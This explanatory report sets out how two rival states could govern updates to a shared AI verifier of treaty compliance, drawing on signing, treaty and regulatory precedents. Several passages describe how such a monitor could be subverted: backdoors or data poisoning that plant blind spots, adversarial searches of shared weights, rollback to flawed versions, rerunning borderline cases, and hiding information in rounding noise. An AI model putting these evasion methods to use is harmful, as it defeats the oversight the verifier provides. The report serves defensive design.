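# Change control for updating and retraining a jointly governed AI verifier

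## What a jointly governed AI verifier is and why each update reopens the question of trust

A jointly governed AI verifier is an AI system that rival states would own and run together to check whether each keeps an agreement. The agreement might, for example, cap the size of the AI models that anyone may train, or require certain safety tests before a model is used. The verifier would read evidence such as a data centre's activity logs or a training run's code, and report possible violations to all sides. It would need repairs, as other software does, and retraining when the activity it monitors changes. Change control is the engineering term for the rules that settle who may alter a system, after which checks and with whose consent. Engineers usually apply these rules inside one organisation, where somebody can end a dispute by giving an order, but states that suspect each other of cheating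 have nobody with that authority.

No jointly governed AI verifier is publicly known to exist. There are proposals, a little laboratory work and one presidential announcement, mostly about how to get a first version that everyone accepts.

### What it would check, and who has proposed it

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. It calls the state that does the checking the "Verifier". In this report, "verifier" always means the machine, and "parties" means the states that govern it.

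*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of confirming that declared uses of large collections of AI chips follow the rules from that of confirming that there are no undeclared uses. An AI system that reads logs and code can help check declared uses. It receives no logs from a hidden data centre, so finding one requires other methods, such as satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

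The main reason to have a machine read the logs instead of a person is secrecy. The inspected state has reason to fear a human assessor, who will remember the secrets in the logs, whereas technicians can wipe a computer's memory and prove that they did. But as Harack and colleagues point out, the inspecting state may worry that a program with a narrow set of checks will miss what a person would notice. A capable AI model is attractive because it might supply some of a person's judgment, and its memory could still be wiped afterwards.

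Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the clearest proposal for such a shared machine in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They suggested that countries jointly design an "Evaluations Bot". It would test each country's models inside a data centre that both countries trust, and pass on only results that reveal no secrets. They guessed that AI capable of such confidential work was one to four years away. They also noted that a model capable enough for the task may not be trustworthy enough for it.

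*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, by Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google (2025), proposes a "trusted capable model environment", in which people who distrust each other agree on a model, the exact instruction it will receive, and limits on its inputs and outputs. In one example, which resembles treaty inspection, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores private data safely, and the business wants to keep its code secret, so the model reads the code and may answer only YES or NO. The design assumes that the model keeps nothing from one case to the next, that nobody can alter it, and that someone has checked it for known backdoors before use.

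The resulting assurance is weaker than a cryptographic proof because it depends on how well the model does the job. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check colourings of a thousand small random graphs, it was right 35% of the time. That model is now far out of date, so its score is weak evidence about current ones. Newer models still need to be measured, though, and a measurement of one model does not automatically apply to its replacement.

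Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, then built and tested a working version. They ran language models inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that outside software cannot read or change. They used it to answer questions about a private document, compare private lists and search a private database, tasks very different from arms control. All parties also had to trust the company that made the chip, which would be hard for rival states to accept.

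Other proposals give AI a smaller role. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." The convention has never had a standing verification regime, and the last major attempt to create one failed in 2001. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published when few details of the American plan were available, recommends that AI only produce leads for human analysts to review. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, would place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, where they might direct the company's own AI agents, or "trusted external AIs", to search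 its records. They do not say who would build an external AI that both governments trust.

Human review helps with false alarms but much less with violations the system misses, because a missed violation produces no flag to review. The parties therefore still need to trust a verifier that only assists inspectors, at least where there are too many logs for people to read.

### Why the parties would share one

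The simplest alternative is for one side to build the verifier and offer it to the other. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University explains that this would fail in Beijing because nobody can separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, members of the biological weapons treaty would probably also resist a system controlled by one country or one company.

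A more serious alternative is for each side to keep its own checker. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* describes a draft design by Naci Cankaya, based on the judgment that rivals will probably never agree on a chip both can trust. American and Russian negotiators did not manage to in decades of arms-control talks, according to the post. In Cankaya's scheme, optical splitters copy a data centre's traffic to computers belonging to each side. The inspecting state may run any analysis inside a sealed room, but only a short signed verdict comes out.

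This has a large advantage for updates, since each state can presumably improve its own analysis without asking the other to trust the result. But the two checkers can disagree, and the post suggests sending such cases to a neutral third party's computer or to a team of people. If the neutral computer runs an AI model, the states again face the question of who may update that model, although for fewer cases.

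The parties need the verifier's weights to examine it thoroughly, but sharing the weights lets any party search privately for inputs that fool it. Shumailov and colleagues raise this danger about open models generally. A party that had found such a weakness would want to keep the verifier unchanged, and its objections to an update might look exactly like caution.

The United States and China are politically a long way from a jointly governed verifier. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, urged them to limit it to an exchange of technical practices, and an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably out of reach for now. In September,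 Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" that Washington had announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in "The AI arms race has a new front", reports that Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

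### Weights, training and fingerprints

An AI model of this kind consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to compute an output. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers don't choose the individual values, and nobody can yet tell from them everything the model will do.

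A long first round of training on broad material produces a base model. Fine-tuning is a shorter round that starts from the base model's weights and adapts them to a narrower purpose. Fine-tuning can matter politically. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the two countries should back a single laboratory. A commentary at LawAI describes such a lab making one base model and then two fine-tuned versions, each suited to one country's political context and values. This proposal is for a jointly built AI, not a verifier, and it assumes that two governments could accept the same base model and still each want a different product.

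A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint as completely as replacing the whole file would. Two states that hold copies of a model can each compute the hash, and if the values match, they can be confident, for practical purposes, that they hold the same model. If the values differ, the states know that something has changed, but not how much or whether the change matters.

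Hashes also let a party check from a distance what a sealed computer is running. In the scheme Duddu and He use, the party sends a fresh random number, the nonce, and the chip returns

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce),

a signature that it makes with a secret key inside the hardware. The party verifies σ against the hash it expects. The nonce prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. Scher and Thiergart would have the hardware hash the model's weights as well as its code. All this establishes that the approved file is running. Whether the file deserved approval is something the parties have to find out by other means, and after any update the check fails until they agree on a new expected value.

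### Two states and three pending updates

Suppose that two states, A and B, have agreed to limit the size of their training runs. They share a verifier with 8 billion two-byte weights, stored in a 16-gigabyte file. It reads logs and code from each side's declared data centres and reports suspected violations to both. A and B examined the system before allowing it to run, and each keeps a record of its hashes. Three updates are now pending.

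U1 repairs a parser, the small program that turns raw logs into a form the model can use. When the clocks go back in autumn, one hour occurs twice, and the parser mistakes the second set of records for duplicates and drops them. U1 corrects a few dozen lines of code and leaves the weights unchanged, but it isn't politically neutral. If A's data centres change their clocks and B's do not, the fault hides an hour of A's work every year and none of B's, so A may deliberately delay its review of the repair.

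U2 adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that the verifier can recognise a new type of training run. The verifier learned to recognise training by the heavy, constant traffic between chips, but engineers have begun to let separate groups of chips train by themselves for many steps and exchange results only occasionally. The adapter has, say, 40 million weights, or 0.5% of the original 8 billion, which stay unchanged.

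U3 would replace the current model, whose base is several years old, with one fully retrained on a newer base, so all the weights would be new. The new verifier might be much better at reading code, but all the test results that A and B hold are from the old one.

### The dilemma

A and B trust the verifier because they examined it, but they have not examined the version an update produces. They can examine the verifier again after each update, with the expense and suspicion this involves. They can keep the old version, but it will catch less and less as the AI systems and data centres it monitors change. Or they can install updates unexamined and lose the reason for their trust. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), joint work on verification could allow a rival to insert hidden "verification backdoors" and so feign compliance.

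Every update changes the verifier's hash, but the important question is whether it also changes the behaviour in a way that nobody noticed. The three updates differ greatly in how easily the two sides can check this. Both sides can read every line of U1, although a changed parser does alter the model's input. They can compare the verifier with and without U2. U3 may leave no part of the old model to compare except its answers. Harack and colleagues reason similarly about physical equipment, suggesting that inspectors might work intensively at the start, then return when the operator wants to update machines or replace failed ones.

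The parties could perhaps stop the monitored systems from changing to some extent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China, would prohibit research that endangers the agreement's own verifiability. Such a treaty would make the verifier lose effectiveness more slowly. But the proposal acknowledges that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could weaken the agreement, and some of the relevant advances are already public. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that known techniques could together cut the traffic between groups of chips about 10,000-fold. A ban cannot undo the publication of these techniques, so A and B would have needed something like U2 anyway.

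The premise most open to challenge is that trust depends on having examined the thing trusted. People accept monthly phone updates without examining them because they trust the maker and its way of working, and a signature on the file shows that the update came from that maker. Perhaps A and B could likewise agree once on a procedure for making updates and then accept whatever it produced. Scher and Thiergart lean toward this view when they expect both countries to have faith in the Evaluations Bot because of how the two countries designed it.

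This objection seems partly right. If A and B have agreed in advance who writes a patch, who reads it and which tests it must pass, a repair like U1 could go through quickly and without a diplomatic quarrel. But A and B have no equivalent of the maker that a phone's owner can trust. Signatures from both governments on a file would show that both had consented to it, but not that the file does what its author claimed.

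A procedure also constrains its product only as far as it constrains the inputs. U1's inputs are a few dozen lines of code, while U3's are a newer base model and a very large set of training examples, some of which A or B may have supplied. Even if everyone followed the procedure exactly, the parties would learn where the new weights came from but little about how they behave, including whether someone had used the data to plant a blind spot, a kind of violation that the verifier fails to report.

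A and B can agree on the rules once, including that a parser repair needs less scrutiny than a new model, but they would still have to examine each new version for rivals to sensibly trust the procedure. They will also have to change the procedure itself when someone finds an attack that the tests do not cover, and a party that benefits from the gap will have the same reasons to delay that A had with U1.

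## The agreed baseline: what is frozen and how each party checks it

A and B have to agree on what counts as a version of the verifier before they can examine each new one. The baseline is the exact set of weights, code, settings and hardware that both have approved for use. Anything left out of it can change without anyone's consent, so it should include everything that can alter a verdict. A product name would not be enough because, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, cloud providers may silently put a new version of a model behind the old name.

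### What the baseline contains

A and B's list would need at least ten items.

| Item | What it does | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds to an input | Make the model miss violations it used to catch |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens, the numbered pieces a model works with | Present the same log to the model as different numbers |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before each input | Turn "report suspicious runs" into "report clear violations" |
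| Decision thresholds | Convert the model's probability into a verdict | Drop every case between 50% and 60% |
| Inference code | Prepares the input and runs the model | Lose an hour of records, like the parser that U1 repairs |
| Numerical kernels | Do the arithmetic on the chip | Round sums differently |
| Reference databases | List facts such as declared chips and sites | Make an undeclared cluster look declared |
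| Drivers | Let the operating system control the chips | Alter how the kernels run |
| Hardware model | Fixes the type and number of chips | Round sums differently |
| Test sets | Supply the cases for acceptance tests | Let a worse version pass |

Whoever can change the test sets can decide which update passes next, even though the test sets don't affect the verifier's current verdicts. The test sets may also need to stay secret, because a party that knew them could tune an update to pass. Harack and colleagues describe a cryptographic commitment, in which someone publishes the hash of a file and reveals the file later. Each party could enter the hash of its own secret tests in the baseline. When the tests are revealed, the other party could check them against the hash to confirm that nobody had swapped them.

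Freezing the weights alone is not enough, because a change in the prompt can also change a model's output. The standard system prompt of Meta's Llama 3.2 model, for example, includes the current date. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared the model's answers on different GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. When their runs spread over two calendar days, up to 37.6% of prompts produced different text in comparisons that otherwise showed no divergence. The weights were the same, and the effect looked like a hardware difference until the researchers fixed the date. A verifier that needs the date to interpret logs should receive it as a recorded part of the input.

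### The signed manifest, step by step

A manifest lists the baseline's files with a hash for each. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends signing one manifest for a whole model because separately signed files could become mismatched. A and B could adapt the procedure in its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) as follows.

1. Each party hashes every file in its own copy. They can divide very large files, so the 16-gigabyte weights file might become 1,000 pieces of 16 megabytes.
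2. Each party combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one value remains, the root: for four pieces, root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)). A change to any piece changes the root. If A's and B's roots differ, they can follow the mismatch down the tree and find an altered piece among 1,000 in about ten steps.
3. They write the file names, settings and version number in a canonical form, meaning a fixed order and format, so that the same contents always give the same hash. This list goes into the tree too.
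4. Both parties sign the root.
5. Before loading the model, the verifier's computer checks both signatures, recomputes every hash and refuses to start if anything differs. The Coalition advises checking as close to use as possible, ideally just before the model moves from disk into memory.

The program that makes these checks has to run on hardware that both sides have examined, because a corrupted checker could approve anything. Harack and colleagues add that parties wanting extreme assurance could use several hash algorithms in parallel. A and B might each choose one, in case either suspects the other of knowing a weakness in a standard algorithm.

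Most of this is ordinary practice for a single company. According to the Coalition, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A talk at SciPy (2025) described extending the same kind of manifest to datasets and associated files. A and B would need that extension for their databases and tests.

### Joint signatures and public logs

The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, lets a system require signatures from a minimum number of keys, such as any four of six, so that one stolen key is not enough. It also advises keeping the most important keys offline.

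A simple threshold of keys is risky between rivals. If A and B hold three keys each and any four can approve a file, A needs only one of B's keys, which it might steal or buy from an official. *Artemis* (Moore, Kuppusamy and Cappos, 2023) solves this by requiring A's role and B's role to both approve the same file hash, each with a set number of its own keys. If each role needs two of its three keys, A has to obtain two of B's. Uptane, a standard for updating car software, uses this design.

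Moore and colleagues examined 29 past attacks on software distribution and found that the strictest version of Artemis would have prevented all of them. This is good evidence that Artemis protects against stolen keys and rogue developers, but weaker evidence that it would work for a treaty, where a legitimate signatory may be the attacker and can also refuse to sign.

The code that counts signatures needs as much scrutiny as the verifier. Positive Technologies' vulnerability database entry *Update Framework · Tuf · CVE-2020-6174* describes a since-fixed flaw in software for The Update Framework. Someone with one valid key could make several valid signatures and meet the signature threshold alone.

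A party can also misuse genuine signatures. Suppose version 4 of the verifier has a blind spot that version 5 removes. Version 4 still carries both parties' signatures, so B could reinstall it. The Update Framework's *Security* page calls this a rollback attack, and its remedy is to reject files older than those already seen. If A and B want to return to version 4, they can sign its contents again under a higher version number. A related attack combines files from different versions, such as an old parser with new weights. A single root over the whole baseline prevents this.

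The Update Framework also recommends that trust expire unless someone renews it, so that an attacker cannot hide updates forever. Between rivals, a party that wanted less verification could exploit this rule by declining to renew its signature and waiting for the verifier to stop. An expired signature should probably raise an alarm while the verifier keeps running.

A public log makes secret signing harder. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, helped build a tool for signing AI models, and *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced its first full version in April 2025. The tool can store each signature in a transparency log, which is designed so that nobody can quietly remove or rewrite an entry (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*). Companies can then notice if a rogue insider releases a model in their name.

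A and B could require the verifier to accept a baseline only if it comes with proof that its signatures are in such a log. If A signed a baseline with keys stolen from B, B would see an entry it had not made. The log would contain hashes, not weights, so publishing it would not help anyone search the model for weaknesses.

### Why identical files can give different answers

A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

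A language model computes sums with thousands of terms. A GPU splits each sum among many small processors and then combines the results. Cooper and colleagues explain that the software chooses different splits on different chips, and that NVIDIA's specialised multiplication units also round in undocumented ways that vary between generations. Batch size, the number of inputs that a chip processes together, can also change the order of addition. The same log may therefore get a slightly different score depending on what else is in the queue.

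In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this effect of batching on four models with 8 to 12 billion weights, about the size of A and B's verifier. They repeated each test 50 times on three types of NVIDIA GPU and on Huawei's Ascend 910, and recorded the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each step. For about 90% of these tokens, the range across runs was below 0.01%, but for roughly 1% it reached 5%. Larger batches increased the variation.

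The variation was substantial for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and tiny near 0 or 1. With only two candidate tokens, a model turns the gap g between their scores into a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ),

and a small shift δ in the gap changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. The same rounding error therefore moves a 50% probability about 25 times as far as a 99% one. A verifier is most exposed to rounding in exactly the cases where it is least sure.

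The Huawei chip varied about as much as the NVIDIA chips, which matters if A and B buy from different suppliers. But Fu and colleagues did not test whether a Huawei chip and an NVIDIA chip agreed with each other. They also used one GPU at a time, one number format and exam questions in English.

Cooper and colleagues compared chips from three hardware generations, all made by NVIDIA: the A100, L40S and H100. They set the models to always choose the most likely token, which should remove chance. With ordinary arithmetic, the models still produced different text on at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test.

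Their remedy, ReproFuse, replaces the programs for the model's linear layers, the large matrix multiplications that make up most of its computation. It uses 32-bit arithmetic with standardised rounding and sets the order of addition based only on the size of the matrices. In all seven test multiplications, the three chips produced identical bits. In complete runs, the text matched on every problem in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the remaining combination, the output for one problem (0.08%) differed by a single token, but the final answer was the same.

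The model as a whole is not yet bit-identical across GPUs, because ReproFuse doesn't change other operations, including attention, which relates the tokens of a text to each other. The gap between the two highest token scores matched exactly at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and L40S, but at only 9.6% in comparisons with the H100. The text still usually matched because the remaining differences were too small to change the chosen token. Cooper and colleagues found that ten times more precision leads to ten times fewer changed tokens, but no level of precision guarantees that none will change.

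They tested ReproFuse on single GPUs with models of up to about 8 billion weights, and left agreement between different manufacturers' chips as an open problem. Its exact multiplications typically took 2.4 times as long as a less exact mode when generating text and 5.6 times as long when reading input. The slowdown in reading probably matters more for a verifier that reads long logs and returns short verdicts.

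### A verdict that flips between A's and B's machines

Suppose A and B each run a copy of the verifier, A on A100s and B on H100s. The signed roots match. For each log, the model scores two tokens, REPORT and CLEAR, and chooses the one with the higher score. On a log from one of B's data centres, A's machine scores REPORT 0.030 higher than CLEAR, which gives REPORT a probability of 50.7%.

Cooper and colleagues found that, with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, changing chips shifted the gap between the two leading scores by a median of 0.063. If a shift of that size goes against REPORT, it trails by 0.033 on B's machine, its probability falls to 49.2%, and the verdict is CLEAR. A's copy has then reported a violation that B's copy did not, and A may suspect tampering even though every file is correct.

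A and B could add a middle verdict to handle such differences. A lead above 0.5 would mean REPORT, a lead below −0.5 would mean CLEAR, and people would review anything in between. Rounding could still move a case into or out of the middle band, but going from REPORT to CLEAR would take a shift of more than 1.

The band works less well if the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. One changed token early on can change the rest of the text, and the two copies may then reach opposite verdicts, each with a wide lead. In the unmodified models that Cooper and colleagues tested, the texts that diverged did so after 65 to 208 tokens on average, which is early in a long argument.

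Fixing the arithmetic is therefore better where practical. It also prevents two kinds of cheating. Without it, a party that controls the queue could rerun a borderline case alongside different inputs until it got the verdict it wanted, so the baseline should at least fix the batch size and specify which run counts. Harack and colleagues also warn that someone could smuggle information out in the last digits of numbers, which the other side would dismiss as rounding noise. If A and B expect every digit to match, neither can pass off a difference as rounding noise.

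The parties could replay the calculation in occasional disputes. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduced matrix multiplications from three generations of NVIDIA GPU exactly on an ordinary processor (CPU). Cooper and colleagues describe this as an order of magnitude slower, so it suits a contested verdict better than daily use. A replay would let B show that its machine had done the multiplications correctly. The case would still be almost evenly balanced, and people would still have to look at the log.

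### A replaced chip, a refreshed database and new inputs

The verifier's configuration is frozen if every item still matches the manifest. Its behaviour is frozen if the same input still gives the same output, and its performance is frozen if it still catches the same share of violations. Rounding can change behaviour even when the configuration stays the same. Correcting a comment in the code changes a hash, so the configuration no longer matches the manifest, but it doesn't affect behaviour or performance.

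Suppose an A100 fails and a technician replaces it with another. The manifest can list the chip's type and an identifying key inside it, but nobody can hash the chip itself. According to Harack and colleagues, there is no known way to image an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical.

Besides having inspectors watch the repair, A and B could replay stored inputs on the new chip and require identical outputs. This should catch many ordinary faults, but a sabotaged chip could work normally until it received a particular input. If the replacement is an H100, they should treat it as a new baseline, since even an H100 that works correctly may round differently from the original chip.

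A reference database poses a different problem because it is useful only if it stays current. If A and B freeze its contents, every newly declared data centre requires a new baseline. If they freeze only the format, B could add an entry that makes a hidden cluster look legitimate. The Update Framework offers a compromise because it lets a main role delegate authority over particular files. A and B could let a joint registry sign new database entries with its own keys, without giving it any power over the weights or code. Each refresh would still change the configuration, and the log would show when, so the parties could later work out which version of the database the verifier had used for a disputed verdict.

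When B's engineers adopt the new type of training run that U2 covers, the hashes in the manifest still match and the verifier still gives the same verdicts on old logs, but it may miss the new runs. Freezing can also preserve a fault, such as the one that U1 repairs. Signature and hash checks will not reveal either problem, so A and B have to test the verifier on recent logs whose correct verdicts they already know.

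## Which changes need whose consent

Even correcting a comment in the verifier's code requires new signatures from A and B, and they still have to agree on how much to examine before signing.

Reviewing every update the same way would work badly. Suppose the verifier needs 30 changes a year and a full joint examination takes six weeks. If every change needs a full examination, one team can finish eight or nine a year, leaving more than 20 waiting, and a party that likes the current faults can keep them by doing nothing. If every change gets only a quick look, a saboteur can submit a harmful change knowing it will get no more scrutiny than a spelling correction.

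A and B therefore need to define change classes in advance, which set the consent and tests required for each type of update. But anyone with a harmful change will then try to get it into the class with the lightest checks.

### Effect, reversibility and urgency

The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, though it is easy to measure. Raising the reporting threshold changes only one number but can hide many violations. Recompiling the parser with a newer compiler might change most of the bytes in the program file without changing the parser's output.

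The consent a change needs should depend on its effect on the verdicts and on the information the verifier releases. A and B can measure part of this by running the old and new versions on the same stored logs and listing every verdict that differs. U1, the parser repair, should alter verdicts only on logs that contain the repeated autumn hour. If other verdicts change too, the patch does more than described.

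A change to the verifier can be irreversible even though restoring the old file takes minutes. If the changed version missed a violation and the computer then wiped the log to protect secrets, nobody can go back and check. A and B could make more changes reversible by keeping recent logs in sealed storage, where an earlier version could reread them. But they cannot reverse a disclosure, so an update that lets the verifier explain its verdict in a paragraph, instead of answering yes or no, is a serious change even if it takes little code.

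Urgency affects when the parties examine a change, but they should examine an urgent change as thoroughly as any other. A crashed verifier may need a repair today, but a saboteur could have caused the crash in order to supply the repair.

### Technical and substantive changes in law

Treaties often separate technical changes, which alter how states carry out an agreement, from substantive ones, which alter what they owe each other. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. It let a joint commission change the treaty's Protocol, which held the detailed procedures, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations.

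*Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a State Department fact sheet by the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, explains why this limit mattered in Washington. The two countries could use the commission to negotiate an amendment to the treaty, but the amendment would still need the Senate's consent. The Senate was considering New START when the fact sheet appeared, so the department had a reason to stress how little the commission could do alone. The arrangement wasn't unusual, however, and the Bureau lists the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Open Skies Treaty among other treaties that provide for similar powers.

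This legal distinction does not match the engineering one. U3 replaces all of the verifier's weights, but a lawyer could reasonably call it technical because it does not change the limit on training runs or each side's duty to supply logs. A and B can use the law to determine when their governments must amend the agreement, but it is much less useful for deciding how closely their engineers should examine a new model.

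### The test-ban treaty's two procedures

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, has a separate procedure for each of the two kinds of change. Nobody has used either procedure, because the treaty is not in force. It must first be ratified by 44 listed states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not done so. The deadlines below therefore come only from the treaty's text.

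Article VII, as printed in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), allows a formal amendment to any part of the treaty. A majority of member states must first support holding a conference. The conference adopts the amendment if a majority of all members vote for it and none votes against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. A state can therefore block an amendment by voting against it, or by voting for it and never ratifying it, as an article-by-article analysis on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website notes.

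The simplified procedure is for administrative or technical changes:

1. A state sends its proposal to the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical staff and has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, decides whether the change really is technical and recommends adoption or rejection. It has 90 days.
3. All member states then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
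4. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council recommends or the full Conference of member states sets a different period.

The Council's 90 days run from "its receipt", which could mean receipt of the proposal or of the Director-General's evaluation. FAS reads it as the proposal. In that case the 60 days fall inside the 90, and a change that used all the time allowed would take

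90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days.

If the Council's clock starts only when the evaluation arrives, the total is

60 + 90 + 90 + 180 = 420 days.

The Director-General and the Council could work faster, and the Council could recommend a shorter wait at the end, but nobody can shorten the 90 days for objections. If a state objects, the matter goes to the next session of the Conference. The Conference holds regular sessions once a year, so a badly timed objection could make the whole process take about two years.

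These periods are far too long for most of the verifier's repairs. If A and B submitted U1 in September and used the full 360 days, the clocks would go back before the repair took effect, and the fault would hide another hour of A's work.

Two features of the procedure are still worth copying. First, silence counts as consent, so a state that wants to stop a change has to object openly. Under this rule, A could not block U1 by failing to respond. Second, the treaty names the parts that the simplified procedure can change. These include the lists of monitoring stations and of the measurements used to screen out earthquakes and other harmless events, but not the rules for on-site inspections, however technical the proposed change. A and B could similarly list the parts of the baseline that never qualify for light review, such as the decision thresholds and the test sets.

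The treaty's method of settling disputes would not work with only two parties. When a state objects to a change, the Conference tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, can approve the change by a two-thirds majority of those voting. If only two parties vote, that majority requires both, so the objecting state could still block the change.

### Approving future changes in advance

A company that sells AI software for reading medical scans may want to retrain it every few months, and in the United States each significant change normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's current guidance, describes how to get permission for a series of changes before making them.

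The plan has three parts. A description of modifications lists the intended changes and the performance each should reach. A modification protocol sets out how the company will gather data, retrain the software and test it against pass marks set in advance. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the company can make the listed changes without asking again. If a change misses a pass mark, it counts as a deviation, and the company will probably need a new application before using that change. The guidance is only advice, but a 2022 law gives authorised plans legal effect.

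A plan for the verifier could cover adapters like U2. It might require that the original weights stay fixed, that both sides choose the training logs, and that the new version catch 95% of test cases of the new type without losing more than one percentage point on any old type. Later adapters that met these terms could go ahead without a new negotiation. The plan would have to be narrow, because a plan for "improvements to detection" would commit A and B to accepting almost anything. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific modifications.

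Small losses could also add up. If five successive adapters each lower the verifier's score on an old type of violation by one percentage point, all five pass, but the score has fallen by five points. An FDA rule on medical devices suggests a remedy. When a company seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an older one that has a plan for changes, the FDA has to compare it with the older device as it was before any changes under that plan. A and B could likewise measure every adapter against the last version they examined in full.

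The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the law. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes to it do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the original assessment. Providers of many high-risk systems carry out that assessment themselves, so the planned changes may have had no outside approval, which rivals sharing a verifier could not accept. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might not cover a treaty verifier.

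Both schemes assume that the maker mostly wants its product to work and that a regulator can punish it for breaking the rules. A and B would have to write their plan knowing that one of them might choose pass marks that a sabotaged adapter could meet.

### Screening questions from nuclear plants

Some changes will fit no plan, and the parties need a quick way to sort them. The operators of American nuclear plants do this with 10 CFR 50.59, a federal regulation on which modifications they may make without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the current text, eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, there are eight criteria. An operator needs an amendment to its licence if a change would do any of the following:

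- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either (four separate criteria);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit on the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of analysis in the plant's safety report.

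If none applies, and the change does not alter the technical specifications in the licence, the operator can go ahead. It must keep a written evaluation of its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

A and B could adapt these criteria into five questions, with a yes to any of them sending the change to the approval board, the joint body that accepts or rejects changes to the baseline:

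1. Could the verifier miss more violations of any listed type?
2. Could it raise more false alarms against either party?
3. Could it fail in a way that the current version cannot?
4. Could it reveal anything that it does not reveal now?
5. Does the change affect how the parties test the verifier?

Question 5 corresponds to the criterion on methods of analysis, and it would catch any change to the test sets.

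According to a 1999 NRC staff paper, plants previously had to ask whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question", and in 1998 the Commission told its staff to draft a rule that would allow minimal increases in risk. Without a similar allowance, A and B would send nearly every change to the board, because almost any change to a model alters a few borderline verdicts. But rivals could argue for months over what counts as "minimal", so A and B should replace the word with a number, such as one percentage point on an agreed set of logs.

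The NRC now wants to loosen the rule further. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators use calculated probabilities of serious accidents to show that an increase is minimal. Operators could also adopt some new methods of analysis without approval if they validated them through an NRC-approved programme. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC would then review the process that establishes a model's credibility instead of each model. The NRC hoped to finish the rule around the end of 2026. It had not done so by 28 October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the same executive order.

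This resembles the suggestion that A and B agree once on an update procedure and then accept whatever it produces. The NRC can take this approach because it can inspect the plant afterwards and withdraw the licence of an operator that abuses its freedom, but B has no such power over A.

### Emergency repairs

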